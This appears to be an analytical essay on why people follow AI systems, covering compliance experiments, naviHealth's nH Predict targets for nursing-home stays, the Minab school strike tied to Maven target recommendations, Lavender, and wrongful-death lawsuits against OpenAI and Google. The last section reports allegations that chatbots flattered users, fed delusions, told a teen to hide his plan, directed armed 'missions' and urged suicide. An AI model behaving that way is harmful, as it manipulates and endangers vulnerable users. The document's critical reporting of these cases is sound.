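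Whether the AI gives orders or advice probably also matters, but these experiments don't isolate that effect. A person can ignore a paragraph of advice without defying anyone, so the identity of its author matters less than it does when an employee receives a supervisor's instruction. To separate the effect of an order from that of a supervisor's position, researchers would have to present the same AI supervisor's message as an order to some employees and as a suggestion to others.

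Harm alone does not explain the differences, because the source affected volunteering but not lying. People may also fail to notice that they are doing harm. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. An employee who would refuse an order to discriminate can still accept a discriminatory recommendation if it looks like an ordinary assessment of an applicant.

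Some of the gap between human and AI supervisors may come from asking people to imagine the situation. People give up nothing by promising 416 hypothetical hours of volunteering, and they are poor at predicting responses to authority, as the Yale students' forecast for Milgram's experiment showed. People who say they would refuse an AI boss may be expressing a low opinion of AI bosses more than a readiness to disobey one. The incentivised experiment by Lanz and colleagues suggests that the gap is real, but it does not show that the gap would be as large in an actual job.

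Doubt matters most when people follow an AI because they rely on its judgment. In the drone task, people could not check their memory, so a second opinion had some value to them. In the coins task, they knew exactly what following the rule would cost. The rates in the two experiments look similar, at 67 and 64 percent, but the reasons behind them are quite different. Telling participants that the robot was only guessing should greatly reduce the first figure, but information about ChatGPT's accuracy would probably not change the second.

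### Closeness to the rule setter

The coins experiment is also relevant to engaged followership because Suri and colleagues measured how close participants felt to ChatGPT and to other Prolific users. Participants moved two circles together until the overlap matched the relationship, on a scale from 1 to 11. Closeness averaged 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for another Prolific user.

In the questions about other people's disapproval, participants who felt closer to the rule setter were more willing to comply. When ChatGPT had chosen the rule and there was little disapproval of breaking it, 51 percent of those who felt closer would follow it, compared with 37 percent of those who felt more distant. When nearly everyone disapproved of breaking it, the figures were 82 and 66 percent. The pattern was the same when a human had chosen the rule.

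Compliance rose by about 30 points in both groups as disapproval increased, so participants who felt closer to ChatGPT were more compliant at every level but no more sensitive to other people's views. This differs slightly from the researchers' conclusion that closer participants base their behaviour more on what others think. In the coins task, 67 percent of those who felt closer followed ChatGPT's rule, compared with 62 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

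This gives engaged followership some support. If people can identify with a machine, closeness to an AI should go with compliance, as closeness to a person does, and in participants' answers it did. But the researchers did not assign closeness, and participants rated it after deciding whether to follow the rule, so some may have felt closer to the rule setter because they had complied. Those who felt closer also believed more strongly that people should follow rules in such situations, so a general respect for rules could explain both the closeness and the compliance. *The Effect of Supervisor Identification on Unethical Pro-Supervisor Behavior* (2020), a survey of Korean employees, has a similar limitation. Employees who identified strongly with a human supervisor were more willing to act unethically for that person's benefit, but the researchers did not assign how strongly they identified.

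The experiment did assign the rule setter, which affects closeness. People in the ChatGPT group felt about 1.75 points less close to their rule setter than people in the human group. In the questions about others' views, each extra point of closeness was associated with roughly two percentage points more compliance, so closeness would predict about 3.5 percentage points less compliance in the ChatGPT group. The estimated difference was about three percentage points in that direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The lack of a clear difference between ChatGPT and the human does not count against the theory, because the difference it predicts is so small.

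A related experiment described by Suri and colleagues is a harder test of engaged followership. The rule came from either a supporter of the participant's own political party or a political opponent, and compliance was much the same, even though political opponents are about as clear an outgroup as a researcher can assign. A defender of the theory could reply that it concerns people who harm others for a cause they believe in, and that waiting for a plus sign serves no cause. But in that case, the closeness ratings from the same task are also weak evidence for the theory.

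## Insurance staff told to follow an algorithm on patient care

Participants in most experiments can refuse without losing anything that matters to them. Staff at naviHealth, an American company that manages care for health insurers, said they could lose their jobs if they departed too often from a computer's forecast. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported this in 2023 in four articles for the health news outlet STAT. The articles are reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, disputes much of their account.

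naviHealth works mostly for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays these plans a fixed amount per member, so they keep more of it when members use less care. Care after a hospital stay is an obvious place to save. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907.

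### From forecast to denial

naviHealth's forecasting program is called nH Predict. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program looks for similar people among six million earlier patients. It then produces a report with scores for mobility and mental capacity, the care the patient will probably need, an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, the estimate was 16.6 days.

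The case manager collects the medical records, talks to the patient and the nursing home, and decides whether to ask for more days or recommend that payment stop. A physician at naviHealth makes the final decision. Under one training document, the denial was scheduled before anyone knew how well the patient would recover. Case managers were to mention the tentative discharge date on their first visit and raise it again 24 to 48 hours before the denial.

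Walter's insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress or get to the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

The company says that "the NaviHealth predict tool is not used to make coverage determinations" and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. But records that Ross and Herman obtained show that a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast of 16.6 days when arguing that Walter no longer qualified. The forecast was part of a physician's reasoning about coverage in her case, though one file is not enough to tell how common this was.

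### How the target worked

According to internal documents, naviHealth's target for case managers in 2022 was to keep nursing home stays within 3 percent of the forecast days. For 2023, the target was less than 1 percent. naviHealth added up the days across patients, so under the 2023 target, ten patients with forecasts totalling 100 days had to stay less than 101 days between them. Former employees said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

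The company does not deny that the 1 percent target existed. A spokesperson said the target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson also said supervisors did not apply it to the care of individual patients and would look into the reasons if someone missed it. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care".

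Amber Lynch, the only former case manager whom STAT named, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. Her account supports the claim that missing the target had consequences, but it does not show that this alone was enough to get someone fired.

If the program predicted 17 days and a patient needed 25, the program was wrong, but under the target the eight extra days counted against the case manager. She could not dispute the average of six million patients, so she could meet the target only by changing how long her own patients stayed. If one stayed eight extra days, others had to leave early to make up for it, which gave her a reason to end a patient's care even if nobody ordered her to.

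Even a forecast that was right on average would have left many case managers over the limit. Suppose a case manager handles 50 patients a month, each with a forecast of 17 days, and their stays vary independently around the forecast with a standard deviation of five days. The forecasts total 850 days, and 1 percent of that is 8.5 days. The standard deviation of the total is

5 × √50 ≈ 35 days

so she would miss the target by chance alone in about four months out of ten. With a 3 percent target, she would miss it in about one month out of four. Company-wide figures would even out this bad luck, but figures for one person would not.

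The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. If a patient with a 17-day forecast returned to hospital after three days, the case manager would have 14 extra days to use on other patients. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If that year's target left them out, the target tightened by less than the change from 3 to 1 percent suggests.

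Staff were also under pressure to follow the forecast in their daily work. They did not have to justify agreeing with it, but when they requested more days, supervisors questioned them and wondered whether those who kept asking needed retraining. One case manager had 27 patients, and had recently had 40, which left little time to argue for any of them. naviHealth also explicitly told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date in the forecast.

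Physicians could have made every decision to deny care, as the company says, even if the forecast largely determined the outcome, as the staff say, because a physician is less likely to grant extra days that no case manager has requested. The federal agency that runs Medicare has told insurers they may not end this kind of care because of a prediction alone. But the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations points out that the agency has not specified how companies should keep a predicted length of stay from influencing the reviewer.

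### What the Senate found and where the lawsuit stands

The subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from three insurers: UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS. Their main findings concern prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve care before it starts. UnitedHealthcare refused a growing share of prior authorization requests, according to its own data.

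| Year | Requests denied, all facilities for care after hospital | Requests denied, skilled nursing facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% |

Denials for skilled nursing facilities rose from about 3,000 a year to about 34,000. But these figures cover admissions, while the staff targets covered length of stay. They also don't show that nH Predict caused the increase. The denial rate for skilled nursing had already tripled by 2020, before UnitedHealthcare moved this work to naviHealth in 2021. A 2022 company presentation described a care coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay, but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the tool did not decide admissions and that any suggestion otherwise was an error.

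The subcommittee cited media reports about the staff targets and made no finding of its own. It concluded only that insurers "may be pressuring human reviewers" to follow predictions in some cases. It also cited media reports of "informal pressure campaigns" that would be unlikely to appear in official communications. That description understates STAT's evidence, because naviHealth had put the target in a written list of performance goals.

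Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from it. The complaint cites STAT for both the 1 percent target and the discipline, so it is not independent evidence of either.

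The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The plaintiffs infer this from their belief that more than 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, a figure from a study of a different type of insurance plan. If both figures were right, about two in every 1,000 denials would be reversed. People with strong cases are also probably the most likely to appeal. The 90 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about denials that nobody challenged, or about how many days the forecasts were off.

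In February 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the suit to continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. The records go back to November 2017 and could show how often anyone was punished for missing a target. For now, the evidence of such punishment comes mainly from former employees. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict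 to replace physicians' decisions, but not the program's source code or data. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add the defence that courts may not second-guess insurance prices filed with a regulator. The patients' side argued in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company could have raised it months earlier. The case had still not gone to trial when Potter reviewed it in late September in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). The heading of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that three people who had sued in their own names were by then represented by their estates.

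### Why staff went along

Some employees did talk like people in Milgram's agentic state. One said, "I'm part of this gear that's turning, that's grinding out savings." Lynch told angry families that she was just a messenger and that a physician would make the final decision. This division of labour resembles the Milgram condition with the highest obedience, in which someone else pressed the switch. At naviHealth, the case manager could attribute the decision to the physician, who could in turn cite the case manager's file. A supervisor admitted that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

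But these employees still felt responsible. The one who spoke of the gear had just said, "I'm doing that." Lynch found it hard to look patients in the eye. She may have called herself a messenger to calm people who were screaming at her and blaming her for a system she barely controlled, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Like Götz's participants with the beetles, staff seem to have felt both bound and responsible.

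Engaged followership fits the executives better than the case managers. Patrick Conway, who ran the Optum unit in charge of naviHealth, argued publicly that people would rather recover at home and that the company should get them there as soon as possible. One former care coordinator agreed, because patients at home are less likely to catch infections. Other staff identified with the patients. Lynch said she had gone into health care to help people and realised that at naviHealth she was "just a moneymaker for this company". Employees like her complied without believing in the cause. Many more staff may have believed in it than STAT's articles suggest, since the reporters interviewed only a handful of mostly former staff, and UnitedHealth told the court that thousands had worked on these denials.

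Trust in the forecast explains even less of the case managers' behaviour. Several former employees found nH Predict useful for understanding a patient's condition but objected to how managers applied it. One case manager was immediately sceptical when the program predicted 17 days of care for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. In 2021, staff complained that physicians had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. These employees had checked the output and thought it was wrong, so they were not showing automation bias. The physicians may have been, if they accepted the forecast without reading the notes.

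Staff were already using nH Predict when Optum, a division of UnitedHealth, bought naviHealth in 2020, so comparing the periods before and after the sale can help separate trust in the program from pressure by management. Former employees said that after the sale, the program went from a tool for anticipating a stay to one where "you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". If they are right, staff complied more because of the new management, not because they trusted the forecasts more. The comparison is rough, since Optum also hired many more clinicians and standardised their training. Walter's insurer had also followed the forecast almost to the day in 2019, so the pressure cannot all have started with Optum.

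A wish to avoid confrontation would, if anything, have led staff to approve more days, since that could have prevented many of their worst confrontations, which were with families and nursing homes. Staff also had to explain themselves to supervisors, but their jobs were at stake in those conversations, so awkwardness was not the only reason to avoid them.

Fear of losing their jobs explains most of what these employees described. A case manager told one patient's daughter, "You have to stay in your lane or else." Former case managers said they often had to choose between their performance and their conscience. An employee who needs the salary can obey without thinking the authority is legitimate or handing over any responsibility. Paying Caspar's volunteers five cents per shock made them refuse less often, and a threat to someone's livelihood is presumably far stronger. In experiments, people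 complied less with AI supervisors than with human ones. Fear for their jobs helps explain why naviHealth staff still followed a program, since human managers enforced its number.

If fear of consequences was the main motive, staff should have approved more care once the pressure eased. A rough test of this came in November 2023, when naviHealth lifted separate restrictions on which patients its frontline staff could approve for admission. The company said an internal review prompted the change. One employee said of the old rules, "You tied our hands so tight," and described colleagues' surprise at suddenly being free to approve care. The employee seems to have followed the rules without believing in them, but there are no figures on whether approvals rose.

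Targets can also increase compliance by changing who stays. If employees who keep asking for more days resign or lose their jobs, the remaining staff will follow the forecast more closely, even if none of them has become more obedient or trusting. Milgram counted volunteers who walked out of his laboratory as refusals, but at a company, the next month's figures leave out employees who have left.

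## The strike on a school in Minab and AI target recommendations

naviHealth's case managers met their patients and often knew that the forecast was wrong. The American staff who prepared targets for the first day of the war against Iran worked from records, and they had very little time. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An AI system had reportedly recommended the site.

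### The school and the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, showing that the building was inside the base until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

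American databases reportedly still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but nobody updated the entry.

The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If that is right, it was taken in about 2019, when the wall was already up and the playground was visible from space, so its age can't be the whole problem. Either nobody looked at the imagery closely, or people looked and trusted the label more than the picture.

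The missiles struck between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., during the school week. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes a report by a UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which found that the first missile hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had since moved. The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base.

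There is no final count of the dead. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the number at 156, including 120 pupils, and that the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168. The mission's chair spoke of more than 168 in March, and Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175, as The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reported that month. The mission's later figure of 157 is probably the best, because it comes from an investigation rather than the first weeks of a war.

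### Who fired, and at what

The evidence that the missiles were American is very strong. Weapons specialists identified them as Tomahawks, and no other country in the war fires them. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had carried out the strike. By then, according to three unnamed sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which pointed to the United States. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, testified that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The government has not formally accepted responsibility.

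The UN mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the base. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

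Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked a girls' school on purpose. The mission's finding is compatible with that, because it accuses the military of recklessness and does not claim that anyone knew children were inside. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". In the mission's view, the military knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked without checking properly.

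Accounts differ on why the building became a target. The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The reporting based on American officials describes an old database entry instead. Both could be true, since a commander could plausibly be in a building recorded as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The difference matters for the role of AI because somebody must have paid attention to this building shortly before the strike if planners acted on a fresh report about one man, but possibly nobody did if they worked through a list of old sites.

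### Where Maven comes in

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used it to pick out top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked inside Maven. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, calls Claude an additional reasoning layer. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

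Maven's recommendations are one step in a longer process. Analysts first describe a site in the military's intelligence databases. Maven uses those records and other data to put the site on a list of proposed targets. Staff then vet the list, and a commander decides what to strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently. It also cannot correct the databases, so if an entry describes a school as a military facility, Maven starts from that description.

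The account of the second and third steps for Minab comes from unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, whom Bloomberg cited in an investigation published in September 2026. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. Erfan adds that some of these staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that it did not do so for Minab.

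The Pentagon has published no findings, and Bloomberg's sources described several failures, only one of which was overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI therefore goes too far. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a rival account. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound had probably been on a target list the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and human reviewers would have checked the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. On this view, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, not with a naval base that has stood in the same place for years.

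These sources were describing how the process normally works, which is weaker evidence than an account of what people did that week. But their account conflicts less with Bloomberg's than the headline suggests, because the site could have been on the old list for years before Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. In that case, people made the original error, but it would still be unclear whether Maven made anyone less likely to catch it.

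David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The inquiry that could confirm this is still unpublished, but he is probably right, since Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Even so, this would not show that anyone had checked the target, because a commander who approves a list of several hundred sites makes the final decision about each one even if he hasn't looked at any of them.

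### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

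Speed raises the number of mistakes even if the software makes none of its own. Suppose one database entry in 500 describes a civilian building as military, and nobody catches these errors. A force that strikes ten sites a day will hit such a building about once every 50 days, while one that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about two every day. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in his experience often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI "can speed up that type of error" if it simply copies what the military already does.

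The Pentagon also had fewer people whose job was to challenge such assumptions. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon's main centre for reducing civilian harm went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that no specialist in civilian harm assessed the Minab site before the strike.

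The full team might not have saved the school. If a specialist works 12 hours a day and needs two hours to examine a site properly, ten specialists could examine 60 sites a day and one could examine six. With 1,000 targets on the list, even the full team would have had to choose which to examine. It might well have started with sites whose records mentioned civilians, and the record for Minab described a military facility. The team's best chance would have been to compare the old target list with maps and public websites in the weeks before the war, a task on which ten people could have made real progress but one could not.

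Overworked people can make mistakes of this kind without AI. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. But the crew had enemy aircraft within range and had to decide at once, whereas the school in Minab was a fixed building that had stood behind its own wall for about ten years. The time pressure at Minab came from the American plan, and commanders could have chosen a slower one.

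### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also get more information from public sources. Central Command has tightened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

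A comparison with public sources could have caught the error at Minab, because the school's own website contradicted the database. But Maven still can't correct the database, so the wrong entry stays until a person changes it. The upgrade may also encourage staff to rely on Maven to flag bad intelligence, a habit that reportedly contributed to the strike. Maven didn't have that function then. Now that it does, staff have more reason to trust an unflagged target without checking it themselves. Whether the change makes strikes safer depends on how many errors the software misses and how much less people check. The Intercept's sources said in July that the centre for civilian protection still had only nine staff.

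### An earlier case: Lavender

Israel had already used AI to recommend targets in Gaza. In 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call that a system called Lavender marked Palestinian men as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, and that they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

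If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender differs from Minab in that the officers knew the software would not catch errors, whereas the staff at Central Command reportedly thought that theirs would. A 20-second check of the target's sex could hardly have found the one man in ten whom Lavender had wrongly marked. That looks less like misplaced trust than like a decision, by the officers or their superiors, to accept the errors. An outside observer who saw only how short the checks were in both cases would not be able to tell the difference.

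### Did anyone obey the machine?

So far, no account of the Minab strike describes anyone who wanted to take the site off the target list but deferred to Maven, so there is no sign anyone obeyed it in the strict sense. O'Connor mentions media reports of "ignored warnings", but the one warning other accounts describe in detail is an analyst's note from 2019. That note never reached the people who chose the targets, so it could not have made them doubt the choice.

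The staff did obey their commanders. In the last days of February, they were ordered to produce enough targets for an extensive assault, and Maven made that possible. Milgram's theory may apply to the pace of this work, but not to the choice of a particular target. A planner in the agentic state would worry about finishing the list on time and leave someone else to judge whether it was right. Feldstein's complaint that leaders paid too much attention to how many targets they struck is consistent with this explanation. It is equally consistent with an ordinary office that measures its staff by output, as naviHealth did, where nobody needs to feel like an instrument of someone else's will.

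The most direct evidence is for reliance, although it comes second-hand from unnamed people. Staff who expected Maven to flag bad intelligence took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound. This is automation bias, but unlike participants in the simulated drone strikes, who gave up their own answers, staff in the Minab case seem not to have had one.

Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting system that in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, with a confidence score of 90 percent. Maven is a different, much newer system and may be far more accurate. But accuracy at recognising a tank or a launcher in a picture would not have helped here, because the error was in a written record that the software was not designed to check.

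Trust and lack of time are also hard to separate. An officer who has two minutes for a target cannot check it, however suspicious he is of the software. Afterwards he may sincerely say that he trusted the system, because he had no other basis for approving the target. With two hours, he might have looked at the imagery and seen the playground. If so, the pace was the main cause, and he relied on Maven because he had no time to check. Or he might have spent the two hours on something else because he thought Maven had already checked the target.

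There is little evidence for or against engaged followership. The leadership did offer a cause. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January, and Cooper praised AI in March for helping leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". It is unknown what the planners thought of this. Commitment to the mission also doesn't obviously lead to careless checking, since someone who badly wanted to defeat the Revolutionary Guard would not want to fire two cruise missiles at a school. Commitment would explain the strike only if staff had come to see a high number of targets as the cause itself, or if they cared so little about Iranian civilians that the risk didn't seem worth an hour's work. The second possibility is compatible with Haslam and Reicher's theory.

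The confrontation account is plausible but has no direct support. An officer who delayed part of the list on the eve of a war would have had to explain himself to impatient superiors. National security personnel who criticised the Pentagon's approach to civilian harm mostly spoke to ProPublica anonymously because they feared retaliation. But that retaliation would have been for talking to reporters, and someone who feared it could still question a target at work.

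The simplest problem may have been that everyone could assume someone else had checked, which none of the four explanations covers. The analyst had filed his note. Staff expected Maven to flag errors, and Palantir considered data errors the military's responsibility. The commander at the end of the process could assume that a site on the list had passed every earlier review. naviHealth divided the work similarly, though its case manager had at least met the patient.

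### Evidence that would settle it

A military targeting system can log who opened a file and for how long, so there are probably records that could distinguish between these explanations of why nobody caught the error.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | Short checks for all targets on the first day, and longer ones when the pace slowed |
| Reliance on Maven | Shorter checks for targets that Maven ranked highly, even on quiet days |
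| Obedience to commanders | Doubts about a target, followed by approval after an order |
| Avoiding a clash | Doubts that staff shared with colleagues but kept from superiors |
| Commitment to the mission | Staff proposing more targets than anyone had asked for |
| Assuming that others had checked | Many approvals, with hardly anyone opening the underlying imagery |

The war has provided a rough test of the first two. By July, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", so staff presumably had more time for each remaining target. If they then began to reject more of Maven's recommendations, lack of time had been keeping them from doing so earlier. The comparison could only cover the period before Central Command changed its procedures, because the new rules would also make people check more.

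Interviews would help assess the other explanations, but the accounts people give may be self-serving. Investigators have spoken to service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (2026). A person facing blame for the deaths of more than 100 children has a strong reason to say that he trusted the software. The unnamed officials who described overreliance on AI to Bloomberg may have had a similar motive, and those who told Semafor that people were at fault may have wanted to protect the AI programme. Logs and messages from before the strike are better evidence, because the staff who wrote them had no blame to avoid yet.

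Cohen's sources said that by July military leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows the first two stages of a damage assessment. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold back the results of the main inquiry until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released the results when O'Connor wrote more than three weeks after the elections.

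## Chatbot users who acted on what the system told them

Private users talk to chatbots voluntarily and can stop at any time, but some have harmed themselves or others after long exchanges in which, according to their families, the chatbot encouraged or even directed them. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) counts more than two dozen lawsuits over harm linked to ChatGPT alone. The person harmed was usually the user, but *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes a suit in which the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman blame ChatGPT for feeding the delusions of the man who killed her.

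### Three lawsuits

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that over months and thousands of messages it became his "closest confidant" (complaint quoted in Fortune, 2025). McHugh writes in *When The AI Says To Kill* that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to seek support but eventually stopped. When Adam wrote that his brother was his best friend, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still there. Arshad (2025) reports a further allegation that ChatGPT helped him write a suicide note.

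One alleged exchange comes close to an instruction. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his parents might see it and stop him. ChatGPT told him not to, and he did as it said.

OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve on the day the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In its formal answer that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that he had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, was still pursuing the case in August 2026, according to McHugh.

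Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant and mother in Alabama, died by suicide in June 2025. Lawyers acting for her young son sued OpenAI and Altman a year later. AL.com's *ChatGPT convinced an Alabama woman to end her life* (2026) summarises their 50-page complaint. The complaint alleges that Madison started using ChatGPT for emails and work tasks in December 2024, and that over the following months it called her a genius and "my love", named itself Virehn, and told her she was a prophet who would heal humanity by transforming religion. She stopped answering her employer, who fired her. When she wrote that she was spiralling, ChatGPT allegedly told her she was in "rebirth's waiting room".

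In April 2025, Madison spent several days in a psychiatric ward. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT kept supporting her belief that she was a prophet even after she told it that she had been hospitalized and feared she was delusional. It allegedly described her death as a holy act that her mission required and promised she would be resurrected. OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment. The suit is at an early stage, and no jury has heard these claims.

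Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after about two months of conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Gavalas treated a voice version of Gemini as his "AI wife" and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports his father's allegation that Gemini told Gavalas he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. Gemini also allegedly convinced him that federal agents were investigating him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

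This complaint contains the most explicit instructions of the three. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026*, Gemini allegedly directed Gavalas on armed "missions" near the airport between 29 September and 1 October and told him to destroy evidence and witnesses. His father calls the plan a "mass-casualty event". Gavalas went to the area in tactical gear. After the mission failed, Gemini allegedly urged him to take his own life and assured him that his consciousness would outlast his body.

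Google says in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and "referred the individual to a crisis hotline many times". Google adds that its models "are not perfect". The statement doesn't mention the alleged missions. The case is before a federal court in northern California, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, and has not reached a verdict.

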